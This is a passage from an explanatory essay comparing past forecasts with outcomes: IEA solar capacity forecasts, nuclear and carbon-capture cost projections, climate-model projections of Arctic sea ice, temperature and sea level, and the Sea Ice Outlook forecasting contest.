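The IEA's October 2025 report forecast nearly 600 GW of new solar for 2025, and SolarPower Europe later reported 664 GW. The forecast looks about 10% too low, but part or all of this gap may come from the way people count solar capacity.

Solar panels produce direct current, which an inverter converts into the alternating current used on the grid. Developers often install more panel capacity than inverter capacity, because panels rarely run at full power. A plant with 125 megawatts of panels and 100 megawatts of inverters therefore has a capacity of 125 megawatts in direct-current terms and 100 megawatts in alternating-current terms. Neither the IEA's summary of its forecast nor PV Tech's account of the 664 GW specifies which measure it uses, so we can't treat the gap as a forecasting error.

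The IEA later counted just over 600 GW for 2025, almost exactly what it had forecast. This is the safer comparison, because an organisation is more likely to use the same counting method both times. It is also an easy test of the forecast, since three-quarters of the year had passed when the report came out.

Counts can differ even among groups connected to the IEA. Solarserver's *IEA-PVPS-Bericht* (2026) reports that the IEA's Photovoltaic Power Systems Programme, a research collaboration, puts the 2025 additions at about 690 GW. The Programme counts 415 GW in China, compared with SolarPower Europe's 382 GW, and this gap is larger than the difference between their world totals. With counts ranging from 605 to 690 GW, a 10% error in a forecast for a single year may tell us little. The uncertainty hardly matters for the 2019 forecast of 120–125 GW, which is far below the entire range.

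Official figures can also miss solar panels. The IEA estimates that Africa imported about 60 GW of solar equipment from China between 2020 and 2025, but recorded additions came to less than half of that, Mail & Guardian reports. Satellite images showed over 50% more large-scale solar capacity than official records did, which still left almost 30 GW unexplained. Some of those panels are in warehouses and some have left the continent, but others are probably in use on roofs and missing from the official figures. If so, past forecasts were even further behind than they appear. The effect on the world total is small, since the African gap in 2025 was 16 GW.

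### The cut in 2025 and the edition of 2026

In October 2025 the IEA lowered its renewables forecast after repeatedly having to raise it. It cut expected additions of all renewables over 2025–2030 by 5%, or 248 GW, and solar made up over 70% of the reduction, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*. The IEA now expected 140 GW less solar in the United States, where the government was ending tax credits early and restricting permits on federal land, and 129 GW less in China because of the move to auctions. Higher forecasts for India, the Middle East and some other markets offset part of these cuts.

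The revised forecast had annual solar additions dipping slightly in 2026–2028, passing 600 GW again in 2029 and approaching 700 GW in 2030. So far the dip looks right, though a reader who knew Hoekstra's chart could easily have dismissed the forecast as another flat line. SolarPower Europe expects Chinese installations to fall by 24% in 2026, the first annual drop in over 20 years, and they were down 55% after nine months. Extending the 12% growth of 2025 would have given global additions of about 744 GW for 2026, over a fifth above SolarPower Europe's central estimate.

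For its 2025 forecast, the IEA could point to specific decisions by governments in two large markets, whereas its earlier scenarios stopped growth everywhere at once, as soon as the projection began. This makes the 2025 forecast more credible than its resemblance to the earlier ones would suggest, although being right about a dip in 2026 would be little evidence that it is right about 2030.

Policy changes can raise forecasts just as abruptly. When the US government extended its solar tax credits by two years at the end of 2020, Wood Mackenzie added 17.7 GW, or 17%, to its US forecast for 2021–2024. Forecasters can hardly avoid errors from policy changes without predicting elections and legislation. But these errors can be in either direction, so they are a poor explanation for a decade of misses in the same direction.

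The 2026 edition of *Renewables*, published in November, forecasts 3,600 GW of new solar over 2026–2031 (Solarserver, *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt*, 2026). More than half will come from large plants and most of the rest from systems on homes and businesses, according to *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026). The 2025 edition gave the same total for 2025–2030. Both periods include 2026–2030, so the forecast for those years has probably changed very little.

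In the new edition, the IEA again forecasts that annual additions will stay near their latest level. It expects additions of all renewables to total almost 4,800 GW over the six years, an average of about 800 GW a year, slightly below the roughly 820 GW added in 2025. The edition presents this as rapid growth, and the total is nearly 60% higher than in the previous six years. The IEA expects the disruption of oil and gas supplies since the Iran war began in February 2026 to speed up construction in India, Southeast Asia, Africa and the Middle East. It expects China's share of additions to fall from over 60% in 2025 to an average of 53%.

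The IEA's solar forecasts are no longer the lowest. Its 2025 forecast, added to the roughly 2.2 TW installed by the end of 2024, implies 5.8 TW in 2030. In 2025 the consultancy GlobalData forecast 4.8 TW for 2030. SolarPower Europe forecasts 6.6 TW, down from its previous figure of 7.1 TW. SolarPower Europe's forecast implies about 720 GW of additions a year from 2026 to 2030, compared with about 600 GW in the IEA's 2025 edition. If SolarPower Europe's counts remain 10% above the IEA's, that would account for about half of the difference.

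The attention paid to solar can make the overall record of energy projections look worse than it is. *Chart of the Day* (Hannam, 2026) describes a new book that again charts the IEA's underestimates of solar. Way and colleagues say that both the IEA and the integrated assessment models have done better on oil and coal, but no comparable chart for those fuels has become famous.

### Nuclear power and carbon capture

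Farmer and Lafond noted that forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. The average projection of solar costs for 2020 was too high by a factor of nearly four. These errors are similar in size, but the nuclear forecasters expected too much progress and the solar forecasters too little. Lowering every cost forecast to correct for the solar error would have made the nuclear forecasts worse.

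Nobody could have told from nuclear power's rapid growth that it would turn out differently from solar, wind and batteries. In the 1970s its output was growing about as fast as those three have grown recently, according to Way and colleagues. It then levelled off, so someone who extended the 1970s growth would have forecast far too many reactors.

Costs were a better signal. The costs of solar, wind and batteries fell steadily as production grew, whereas nuclear costs stayed flat or rose. Wright's law extends whatever relation between cost and production appears in the past data, so it would have forecast further rises if fitted to rising costs. The mistake was to assume that reactors would get cheaper with experience when there was little sign that they had.

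Carbon capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the exhaust of power stations and factories and stores it underground, has also not become any cheaper, despite considerable effort. Oil companies have used it commercially for about 50 years, injecting the gas into oil fields to push out more oil. Way and colleagues report this cost record without a set of old forecasts to compare it with, so it is weaker evidence of overshoot than the nuclear record. Still, any forecast that assumed an ordinary learning rate for carbon capture was too optimistic.

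A floor cost would have been reasonable for a coal plant with carbon capture. The plant still has to buy coal, so its electricity can't cost less than the fuel, even if the capture equipment is free. The 2021 working-paper version of Way and colleagues' study makes this point, and fuel prices have shown no long-term fall in about 140 years. Sunlight is free, so solar power has no such limit. Modellers could have used this difference to decide where a floor belonged, instead of choosing one for solar and revising it later.

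Steadily falling costs are also unusual. Way and colleagues say that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. So little change is a sensible starting point when forecasting the cost of a technology with no record of falling costs, but solar's costs had been falling for several decades when the nine teams made their projections.

Nuclear power may soon provide another test of energy projections. The IEA expects global capacity to grow by at least a third by 2035, after more than two decades of stagnation. Over 70 GW of reactors are under construction, and technology companies have signed agreements for, or expressed interest in, a further 30 GW of small reactors, mainly to power data centres. The reactors under construction are stronger evidence of growth than the expressions of interest, but their completion dates are also forecasts.

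## Climate models compared with measured ice, temperature and sea level

Most of the energy projections depended on relations fitted to past data, such as learning rates, and on limits that modellers chose. Climate models instead calculate change from physical laws. They divide the atmosphere and ocean into a grid of cells and calculate how heat, air and water move between them as greenhouse gases build up. Modellers still tune some parts to match observations, mainly processes too small for the grid, such as cloud formation. But unlike a fitted trend, a climate model can project warming that hasn't started yet.

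Climate models help test why forecasts lag because they calculate projections from physics. If lag comes mainly from smoothing past data, or from people's reluctance to extend steep trends, these projections should lag less. For global temperature, they have lagged very little. For Arctic ice, the models showed far too little loss at first, but most have shown too much over the past twenty years.

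### Three sources of error in a climate projection

Someone has to tell a climate model how emissions will change. Scientists express the effect of greenhouse gases and other outside influences as a *forcing*, the change they cause in the balance between the energy Earth absorbs and the energy it gives off, in watts per square metre. Suppose temperature responds by $\lambda$ degrees to each unit of forcing, and forcing rises by $F$. The climate also fluctuates by itself, without any outside cause, and this *internal variability* adds $v$. The measured change is then $\lambda F + v$. A model with response $\lambda_m$ and assumed forcing $F_m$ projects $\lambda_m F_m$, so

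$$\text{measured} - \text{projected} = \lambda_m (F - F_m) + (\lambda - \lambda_m)F + v$$

The first term comes from wrong assumptions about emissions, the second from wrong physics and the third from internal variability.

In an invented example, a model has a response of 0.6 and assumes a forcing of 1.2, so it projects warming of 0.72 degrees. The real response is 0.5, the real forcing is 1.0, and variability cools the planet by 0.05 degrees, so the measured warming is 0.45 degrees. Of the 0.27-degree error, wrong emissions account for 0.12, wrong physics for 0.10 and variability for 0.05. If the modeller had assumed a forcing of 0.75, the projection would have matched the measured warming despite the faulty physics.

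Scientists estimate internal variability by running one model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The runs drift apart, and averaging them cancels most of the variability and leaves the response to the forcing. The real climate is like a single run and contains variability that the average lacks, so a fair test checks whether the measured change falls within the spread of the runs, as well as how far it is from their average.

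### Arctic ice up to 2006

Arctic sea ice reaches its lowest *extent*, the area of ocean with at least 15% ice cover, each September. Stroeve, Holland and colleagues (2007), in *Arctic sea ice decline*, compared the measured decline in extent with the decline simulated by models used for the IPCC's 2007 report. They kept the 13 of 18 models whose average extent for 1953–1995 was within 20% of the measured value. The table gives the change in September extent in percent per decade.

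| Period | Measured | Average of models | Fastest single run | Runs close to the measured trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–2006 | −7.8 | −2.5 | −5.4 | none |
| 1979–2006 | −9.1 | −4.3 | −10.8 | 5 of 29 |
| 1995–2006 | −17.9 | −6.6 | −28.3 | 6 |

Every model projected a decline in ice over the longest period, but the measured decline was three times the average projected decline. By 2006 the average projection of the summer minimum lagged the measurements by about 30 years.

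The comparison depends a lot on the period. Satellites have measured the ice consistently since 1979. Earlier figures combine early satellite data with reports from ships and aircraft. In the record from 1979, the measured trend was about twice the average of the model runs, though a few runs matched it. The trend from 1995 is much less certain, with a standard error of 6 percentage points, because a few years of unusual weather can dominate such a short record.

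Ice loss also varied greatly between runs of the same model. In one American model, it ranged from 2.7% to 10.8% a decade over 1979–2006, although every run used the same physics and greenhouse gases. Differences in simulated weather alone produced rates from less than a third of the measured rate to slightly above it.

Stroeve and colleagues considered two explanations for the gap. Internal variability might have added to the real decline, or the models might have responded too weakly to greenhouse gases. There was evidence for both. Between 1989 and 1995, unusual winds pushed much of the Arctic's thick old ice into the Atlantic, and the thinner ice left behind melted more easily. The models also had known weaknesses. Most didn't represent the mix of thick and thin ice within a grid cell, and the two that best matched the satellite trend had relatively sophisticated ice physics.

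If the models' average response was right, greenhouse gases and other outside influences caused only part of the measured trend. Dividing the models' average trend by the measured one gives 33% for 1953–2006 and 47% for 1979–2006. Stroeve and colleagues also subtracted the models' average decline from the measured series year by year and calculated the trend in what remained, which raised the two shares to 38% and 57%. Internal variability would have to explain the rest, which is a large contribution for it to make over half a century. No model run produced that much, so either the models had too little internal variability or they responded too weakly to greenhouse gases.

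The gap also remains without the extreme losses of the last few years. Up to 2001, the measured decline was 6.9% a decade, compared with 2.2% in the average projection and 4.3% in the fastest run.

The same models that projected too little ice loss in the Arctic projected slightly too much in the Antarctic. On average, they projected that late-winter Antarctic ice would shrink by 1.8% a decade over 1973–2006, but the measured trend was essentially zero. The error is small, and most of the models simulated the Antarctic summer badly anyway.

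### Two more generations of models

Research institutes run their climate models in coordinated rounds so that they all use the same assumptions about emissions. CMIP5, the round after the one Stroeve and colleagues tested, was used in the IPCC's 2013 report. The next round, CMIP6, was used in the 2021 report.

The long-term gap narrowed in both CMIP5 and CMIP6. Stroeve repeated the comparison with CMIP5 in 2012 and found stronger declines than before, though most runs still lost ice more slowly than the real Arctic. In 2020 Notz and the SIMIP Community, a group that compares sea ice models, found that the CMIP6 average gave a more realistic loss of ice for each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted. Most individual models, however, could not reproduce both past sea ice and past global temperature. A model that loses ice at the right speed because it warms the whole planet too fast still underestimates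 how much ice is lost per degree of warming.

Recent measurements of Arctic sea ice fit the argument less well, because the loss has slowed. In *Minimal Arctic Sea Ice Loss in the Last 20 Years* (2025), England, Polvani and colleagues calculated that September extent fell by only 0.29 to 0.35 million square kilometres a decade over 2005–2024, depending on the dataset. That rate is not statistically different from zero, and is a fifth to a quarter of the steepest 20-year rate, which occurred over 1993–2012. The slowdown appeared in every month of the year.

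England and colleagues tested whether such a pause occurs in climate models, using CMIP5 and CMIP6 models with at least ten runs each. They counted the runs in which September ice shrank no faster than it actually did over those twenty years. The share of such runs averaged nearly 20% across models and ranged from 0% to about 40%. Using only the models with the most realistic ice, or the most plausible overall warming, hardly changed the average.

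A 20% chance means the pause doesn't contradict the models. But it doesn't strongly confirm them either, because England and colleagues chose the period after seeing the pause. A pause in at least one of several possible 20-year windows would be more likely. They also looked only for slow loss after 2005. A harder test would count how often the same run lost ice as fast as the Arctic did before 2005 and then as slowly as it did afterwards.

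Still, the pause weakens the claim that climate models lag on sea ice. In over 85% of the models, the average run lost more ice over 2005–2024 than the Arctic did. England and colleagues also cite several recent studies, using different methods, that attribute at least as much of the steep losses of the 2000s to internal variability as to human influence. If so, the gap between models and measurements up to 2006 overstates how much the models underestimated the response to greenhouse gases.

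Two models produced no pauses in ice loss, and both warm strongly in response to greenhouse gases. Correcting the models in 2007 by making them more sensitive might therefore have matched past losses better but left them unable to produce the pause that followed.

Model studies had hinted at the pause in Arctic sea ice loss before it was obvious. In a 2011 study, Kay and colleagues ran one model six times, and two of the runs showed no significant trend in September ice over 1979–2005. In 2015 Swart and colleagues found that seven-year pauses were common in the CMIP5 climate models. England and colleagues call these studies "remarkably prescient", but they picked them out after the pause had happened, and the studies had shown only that a pause was possible, not when one would come. England and colleagues also remark that it would have taken a brave person in 2007 or 2012, just after a record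 low, to predict a long slowdown.

### Where the ice stood in 2026

Arctic sea ice shrank to its 2026 minimum of 4.60 million square kilometres on 12 September. According to NASA's *Arctic Sea Ice Reaches 2026 Annual Minimum Extent* (2026), this ties 2008, 2010 and 2025 for the tenth-lowest minimum since satellite records began. Thoman (2026), in *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum*, ranks it joint eleventh from the same data, but the years are so close that the difference matters little. He also estimates that a typical minimum is now 34% lower than in the early 1980s. The twenty lowest minima on record all occurred in the last twenty summers, so the ice has levelled off at a low extent and has not recovered.

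A no-change forecast made after the summer of 2008 or 2010 would have been almost exactly right for 2026, despite the clear long-term trend. This result depends on the starting year, since the same forecast made after the record low of 2012 would have given too little ice.

Scientists have not settled why the decline slowed. NASA sea ice scientist Linette Boisvert says that more cloud over the past decade has kept sunlight from speeding up the melt. Climate.us' *Arctic sea ice 2026 summer minimum extent tied for 10th lowest* (2026) points to the loss of thick, old ice in the 1990s and early 2000s. The old ice that remains lies near the pole and north of Greenland, where the melt season is shortest, so winter growth and summer melting may now nearly balance.

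The two explanations imply different forecasts. If cloud and other variability have been hiding a continuing decline, the ice should eventually catch up with the long-term trend. If the easily melted ice has already gone, the old rate could not last, and forecasts that extend it will keep predicting too much loss. The models don't resolve this, since about half show a modest slowing in the response to human influence and half a modest acceleration.

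England and colleagues expect Arctic sea ice to return to its long-term decline. Among model runs with a pause over 2005–2024, the pause lasted another five years in nearly half and another ten in about a quarter. An earlier summary of the same research, *A surprising, but not unexpected, multi-decadal hiatus in Arctic sea ice decline* (Polvani, England and Screen, 2025), put the ten-year figure at roughly 30%. In the years just after a pause, the ice in these runs tended to shrink 0.6 million square kilometres per decade faster than its long-term rate.

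The winter ice may already have resumed its decline. Chan (2026), in *Record-low 2025 and 2026 ice extents restore Arctic winter sea ice decline*, showed that two exceptionally low winters reversed the apparent weakening of the 20-year winter trend. A finding that held for every month in data up to 2024 no longer held for winter two years later. When ice extent varies this much, even a 20-year trend can depend heavily on its last few points.

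### The summers that were supposed to be ice-free

Scientists usually call the Arctic ice-free when its ice extent falls below 1 million square kilometres, since some ice will survive along sheltered coasts. In a scenario in which emissions kept growing, the models that Stroeve and colleagues examined reached that level between 2050 and well beyond 2100. Stroeve and colleagues thought an ice-free Arctic would be more likely within this century if the models really did simulate ice loss that was too slow.

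After the record lows of 2007 and 2012, some individual scientists expected an ice-free Arctic summer far sooner. Maslowski and colleagues (2012) extrapolated the recent loss of ice volume to a nearly ice-free summer in 2016, give or take three years. They called this a lower bound for the date, a qualification people easily omit when they repeat the number. The Cambridge oceanographer Peter Wadhams expected the summer ice to collapse by 2015 or 2016. England and colleagues mention both among predictions of an ice-free summer before 2020 that now look too alarmist.

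These dates required the loss of ice to accelerate. The steepest 20-year trend was a loss of roughly 1.4 million square kilometres a decade. If a forecaster had taken the 2010 minimum of 4.6 million as normal and extended that rate from 2012, the forecast for 2026 would have been about 2.6 million, which is far too low, and the ice would not have fallen below 1 million until about 2038. An ice-free summer before 2020 required even faster loss.

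Volume gave an earlier date because the ice was thinning as well as shrinking in extent, so its volume was falling faster in percentage terms. Using volume also made physical sense, because thin ice melts more easily. But the loss of volume has slowed too. England and colleagues put its rate over 2010–2024 at about a seventh of the rate since 1979.

The individual forecasters made almost the opposite of the mistake in the 2007 models. They treated an unusually fast decade as the new trend, while the model averages contained no unusual decades. A forecast midway between the two would have given a date in the 2030s or 2040s, which can't yet be scored. NASA's *Arctic Sea Ice Shrinks to Its 2026 Minimum* (2026) states that at least one summer could be essentially ice-free before mid-century.

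### Seventeen projections of global temperature

Global temperature fluctuates much less than Arctic ice in proportion to its trend, so it is a better test of the models' physics. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, searched the literature up to the early 1990s for every model projection that gave both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide. They found 14 projections in 11 papers, the oldest from 1970. They added the main projections from the IPCC's first three reports and compared all 17 with measurements made after publication, up to 2017 or the end of the projection.

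They made the comparison twice. First they compared the projected warming per decade with the measured warming. Then they corrected for emissions by dividing the warming $\Delta T$ by the rise in forcing $\Delta F$, and expressed the result as the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would imply:

$$\text{implied response} = F_{2\times}\,\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

Here $F_{2\times}$ is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, taken as 3.7 watts per square metre. A model that projected too much warming only because its assumed emissions were too high would pass the second comparison.

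| Comparison | Consistent with measurements | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Warming for a given forcing | 14 | 2 | 1 |

Both comparisons showed errors in both directions, and Hausfather and colleagues found no systematic tendency to project too much or too little warming. This differs from the solar projections, where nine modelling teams all made the same mistake.

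The best-known projection in the set is the one James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988. He gave three scenarios and called the middle one, Scenario B, perhaps the most plausible. It projected 54% more warming than occurred. Its forcing also grew 27% faster than real forcing, mainly because Hansen overestimated methane and halocarbons (a group of industrial gases). Scenario B therefore had about 21% too much warming per unit of forcing (1.54 / 1.27), which is within the uncertainty of the measurements. The emissions assumptions account for roughly half of the error, and the model may account for some of the rest.

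The other two scenarios were deliberately extreme. Hansen expected emissions in Scenario A to be higher than actual emissions, and Scenario C assumed drastic cuts. Projections based on these scenarios should be inaccurate, so their errors in the first comparison are weak evidence of Hansen's skill.

Hausfather and colleagues scored each projection against a no-change forecast, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for doing no better. The average score was 0.69, so the errors were roughly 31% as large as those of the no-change forecast. A no-change forecast is easy to beat when a quantity has a strong trend, as the energy cases showed. For the 1970s projections, though, a forecast that extended the recent trend would have been no better. Scientists then thought the world had been cooling for a few decades, so such a forecast would have got the direction wrong. The early modellers projected warming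 because of what they knew about carbon dioxide, before the temperature record clearly showed warming.

Luck also made some of the models more accurate. Several from the 1970s left out the time the ocean takes to warm, which made them respond too strongly. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak, so the two errors roughly cancelled. RealClimate (2019), a blog where the researchers summarised the study, describes Sawyer's 1972 projection as the most accurate early one but attributes this partly to luck.

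Correcting for wrong emissions assumptions can show that a projection was accurate by luck. When Hausfather and colleagues corrected for forcing, the score of the IPCC's 1990 projection rose from 0.63 to 0.86, and the score of Hansen's Scenario B rose from 0.48 to 0.79. But the score of Mitchell's 1970 projection fell from 0.91 to 0.41, because its error in forcing had offset an error in how much warming it predicted for a given forcing. The average score of all 17 projections stayed at 0.69.

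"Consistent with measurements" is also a fairly lenient test for short or old records. For example, the corrected score for Manabe's 1970 projection could be anything from −0.11 to 0.94. The 17 projections overlap, since three come from one paper by Hansen and nearly all cover the same decades. They are much better evidence against a large, persistent lag in the models than for the accuracy of any particular model.

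Most of the projections assumed too much carbon dioxide in the air, in some cases by 40 parts per million. A critic could mistake this for an error in the physics by looking only at temperatures, or miss it by looking only at the physics. Anyone planning for the actual climate needs both the carbon dioxide assumptions and the physics to be right.

### The heat of 2023 and after

Forecasts for single years depend much more on internal variability, especially on El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that raises global temperature. At the end of 2022, the UK's Met Office forecast that 2023 would be between 1.08 and 1.32 °C warmer than the late nineteenth century. It was about 1.46 °C warmer, well above the range. The Met Office's forecasts for 2024 and 2025 started from the higher level, and both years fell within their forecast ranges.

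The miss in 2023 was larger than an El Niño of that strength would normally explain. One possible cause is cleaner shipping fuel. Sulphur from ships' exhaust helps form clouds that reflect sunlight, and stricter rules sharply cut these sulphur emissions in 2020. England and colleagues note that the reduction may have contributed to extra warming since then, and cite recent claims that global warming has accelerated.

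If warming has accelerated, older projections could begin to lag. But one very warm year is weak evidence of this, just as the record low ice of 2012 was weak evidence that the Arctic would be ice-free by 2016. The measurements that Hausfather and colleagues used end in 2017, so their results can't show whether warming has accelerated since then.

### Sea level

The sea rises because water expands as it warms and because ice on land melts or slides into the ocean. Models of the expansion rest on well-understood physics and a lot of ocean data. Ice sheets are harder to model because their flow depends on conditions beneath them and at their edges, where measurements are scarce.

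Rahmstorf and colleagues reported in 2007 that the sea had been rising at a rate near the top of the range projected in the IPCC's 2001 report. In 2012 they updated the comparison and found that the sea had risen 3.2 millimetres a year over 1993–2011, 60% faster than the IPCC's central projection of 2.0. But global temperature matched the projections well once they removed the effects of El Niño, volcanoes and changes in the sun's output.

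The models did much better over a longer period. Törnqvist and colleagues (2025) checked the IPCC's 1996 report, which gave 8 centimetres as the most likely sea-level rise over roughly the next three decades. Satellites measured 9 centimetres, according to heise online's *Climate change*, so the projection was only about 11% too low. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* explains that the scientists who made the projection had hardly any satellite data to fit it to, so it was a real forecast.

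Extending the sea-level trend of the early 1990s would have given a worse forecast than the 1996 projection. Tulane University reports that the sea has risen an average of an eighth of an inch (3.2 millimetres) a year since the early 1990s, and that the rate doubled over 30 years. If the rate increased steadily, it began at about 2.1 millimetres a year. Extending that exact rate for 30 years would have given a forecast of 6.4 centimetres, a third less than the actual rise of 9.6. The 1996 projection was only a ninth too low, so the physical models anticipated at least part of the acceleration.

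But the ice sheets contributed 2 centimetres more than the 1996 report projected, while the total rise was only 1 centimetre more than projected. Allowing for rounding, the report must therefore have projected about 1 centimetre too much from everything else. As with the 1970s temperature models, the total was fairly accurate partly because errors offset each other, and there is no reason to expect them to keep doing so. If the ice sheets supply a growing share of the rise, underestimating their contribution will matter more in later decades.

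Rahmstorf's comparison found a large lag and Törnqvist's a small one because they tested different reports over different periods. A projected rise of 8 centimetres in about 30 years is 2.7 millimetres a year, well above the 2.0 that Rahmstorf and colleagues took from the later reports. Some of this difference arises because the longer period includes more recent years, when the projected rise was faster. The difference also suggests that newer reports are not always more accurate, at least over a couple of decades.

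More recent projections have done well so far. Slangen (2022) compared the IPCC's 2013 projections with the sea-level rise measured over 2007–2018 and found them highly consistent. The period is short, however, and part of it came before the report was published.

Camargo, Malagón-Santos and colleagues (2026) checked the same 2013 projections region by region in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*. Winds and currents can raise the sea in one region and lower it in another for years, so the team tried three statistical methods for removing this internal variability from the satellite data. With the most effective method, the measurements fell inside the projected 90% range over 96% of the ocean. Perfectly calibrated ranges would be expected to contain the measurements over about 90% of the ocean, so these may be slightly too wide. However, neighbouring parts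 of the ocean rise together, so the 6-percentage-point difference could be chance.

Camargo and colleagues found that the regional projections tended to be too high for the part of sea level rise that comes from added water, mostly melted land ice. The 1996 report's projection of the ice sheets' contribution had been too low. The two results don't cover exactly the same thing, but they don't support a rule that scientists always underestimate melting ice.

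Sea-level measurements alone now lead to much the same forecast as the models. The World Climate Research Programme notes that extending trends in tide-gauge readings from 1970–2023 to 2050 supports the middle of the range in the IPCC's 2021 report. Sea level rose by 5.9 millimetres in 2024, compared with an average of 4.7 millimetres a year over 2014–2023, but 2024 included exceptional ocean warming, so that year alone is a poor basis for a forecast.

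### Do scientists err on the side of least drama?

In 2013 Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues proposed that climate scientists tend to underestimate change because their profession values restraint and scepticism. Scientists also risk more criticism for a false alarm than for a forecast that proves too mild. Brysse and colleagues described this tendency as erring "on the side of least drama". Gambhir gave a similar explanation for cautious cost forecasts, saying that experts fear ridicule if they predict a steep fall.

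Their argument that climate projections lag behind measurements came just after Arctic ice had reached its record low and Rahmstorf and colleagues had found the sea rising 60% faster than projected. Both were good examples of lag at the time, but the decline in ice has since stalled, and other sea level projections have matched measurements well.

Four temperature projections were too warm and three too cool, so they don't fit the idea that forecasts fall behind steady change. Most modellers assumed too much carbon dioxide. Hansen's most plausible scenario, which he presented to Congress, overstated the warming, even though a cautious scientist had good reason to understate it there.

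The direction of the error in modelled sea ice was consistent with professional caution until about 2012, but it's doubtful that caution was the cause. Modellers could have introduced caution when choosing values to tune a model, or by rejecting versions that lost ice implausibly fast, but Stroeve and colleagues found enough physical shortcomings in the models to explain their weak response without it. Caution also doesn't easily explain why most models showed too much loss after 2005, although the modellers may have heard the criticism and compensated for it.

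Maslowski and Wadhams show that individual scientists can err on the side of more drama. They are only two cases, and people remember them because the predictions were dramatic. Brysse and colleagues were writing about scientists as a community, so two individuals don't refute their claim. But the dates Maslowski and Wadhams predicted make it harder to believe that the profession's norms restrain everybody.

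Sea level is the best evidence for the hypothesis. The IPCC's 2007 report left future rapid changes in ice-sheet flow out of its main range because scientists had no agreed way to calculate them. Leaving out a process that would mostly add to the rise makes the range too low, just as a floor cost makes a projected price too high. This kind of caution can occur when a committee decides what to publish, even if the scientists aren't timid, because each of them could believe that the ice sheets would contribute something and still be unwilling to put a number on it.

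Committees can change how they handle such gaps. Kopp and colleagues reviewed how earlier assessments had presented uncertainty about sea level, including what nobody can quantify, and their findings influenced the IPCC's 2021 report. In that report, the IPCC says it can't rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 if emissions are very high. It presents this separately from its likely range, so a planner protecting a city can use the high figure without treating it as a forecast.

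## The yearly contest to forecast Arctic sea ice

Researchers will have to wait decades to check most projections of Arctic sea ice. They also forecast it a few months ahead in a yearly contest called the Sea Ice Outlook, and can check the results each autumn. The median forecast has missed by as much as 1.3 million square kilometres in a single year, but since 2009 it has been too high almost as often as too low.

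### How the Outlook works

The Study of Environmental Arctic Change, an American research programme, started the Outlook in 2008, a year after summer ice shrank to a record low. Anyone may enter, and *400 predictions* (Hamilton and Stroeve, 2016) describes entries from forecasting centres, research teams, informal polls of scientists and members of the public. They all forecast the average extent of Arctic ice in September, which is a little higher than the lowest daily extent that NASA announces each year.

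Entrants can submit a new forecast for each of the June, July and August reports and, since 2021, for an early September report. ARCUS's *2023 June Call for Sea Ice Outlook Contributions* (2023) set a "firm" deadline of 12 June. Entrants therefore submit their June forecasts before most of the summer melt, and the organisers publish the median long before anyone knows the outcome.

Statistical entries mostly use regressions, which relate past September extents to earlier conditions such as ocean temperature or the age of the ice. Physical models simulate the ice and ocean from their current state. Some also simulate the atmosphere, while others use weather from past years. The organisers call entries based on judgement "heuristic", from an expert's guess to an office poll.

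The contest has shrunk from 40 entries in June 2023 to 18 in June 2026, and its organisers have been looking for new funding since their main project ended in 2022. With fewer entries, outliers have more influence, although using the median limits this. In 2015, one entrant extended an earlier trend in extent and thickness and forecast 1 million square kilometres, when the actual figure was 4.63 million. In a group of 30, that entry would lower the average by about 0.12 million but would hardly move the median.

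### The damped-anomaly forecast

A fair reference forecast for September should use the ice that forecasters can already see. The *damped-anomaly forecast* does this with very little information. An *anomaly* is the gap between the measured extent and the long-term trend for that time of year. If $S$ is the trend value for September and $a$ is today's anomaly, then

$$\text{forecast} = S + r\,a$$

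where $r$, usually between 0 and 1, is the share of such an anomaly that has typically lasted until September in past years. Suppose the trend gives 4.6 million square kilometres for September, the ice in early August is 0.5 million below its trend, and 60% of such a gap usually lasts. The forecast is then 4.6 − 0.3, or 4.3 million. The rule shrinks only the anomaly and leaves the trend at full strength, so it has no built-in lag behind a steady decline.

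According to the Met Office's *Briefing on Arctic and Antarctic sea ice June 2026* (2026), extent in early June has no significant correlation with the September minimum, and statistical forecasts from daily extent gain some skill only by mid-July. With $r$ close to zero, the June reference is little more than the trend line.

Blanchard-Wrigglesworth, Bushuk and colleagues compared the Outlook's medians with this damped-anomaly rule in *Forecast Skill of the Arctic Sea Ice Outlook 2008–2022* (2023). The June median had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.48 million square kilometres, slightly better than the rule's. The July median's error was 0.52 million, so an extra month of data didn't help. The August error fell to 0.36 million, but neither the July nor the August median beat the rule, which needs only a trend line and the current extent.

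The median was still more accurate than the individual models, because combining them cancels some of their separate errors. Several entries from early September 2021 and 2022 implied physically improbable values, although the month they were forecasting had already begun.

Hamilton and Stroeve had earlier compared the July median forecasts for 2008–2015 with simpler rules. The July forecasts had a median error of 0.43 million square kilometres, compared with 0.48 million for extending a curved trend, 0.50 million for a straight trend and 0.56 million for the no-change forecast. The advantage is small, especially since the rules used data only up to the previous September, while the entrants also had data from the winter, the spring and the start of the melt.

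### A record low and a rebound

In 2012 the median forecast for average September extent was 4.4 million square kilometres, a little below the 4.6 million measured the year before. Then a large storm in early August broke up the ice, pushed it into warmer water and stirred the ocean so that more ice melted from below. Extent fell by over 2.7 million square kilometres in a month. The September average was 3.6 million, which remains the record low.

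The next year forecasters lowered their median forecast to 4.1 million. But persistent low pressure over the Arctic that summer kept temperatures down and spread the ice out, and extent rebounded to 5.4 million.

In 2012 and 2013 the forecasters erred because they had moved towards the latest figure just before the ice went the other way. They expected 0.8 million square kilometres too much ice in 2012 and 1.3 million too little in 2013, whereas forecasters who lag behind a decline expect too much year after year. Their forecasts averaged 4.25 million over the two years, against a measured 4.5 million, so they had the general level of the ice roughly right.

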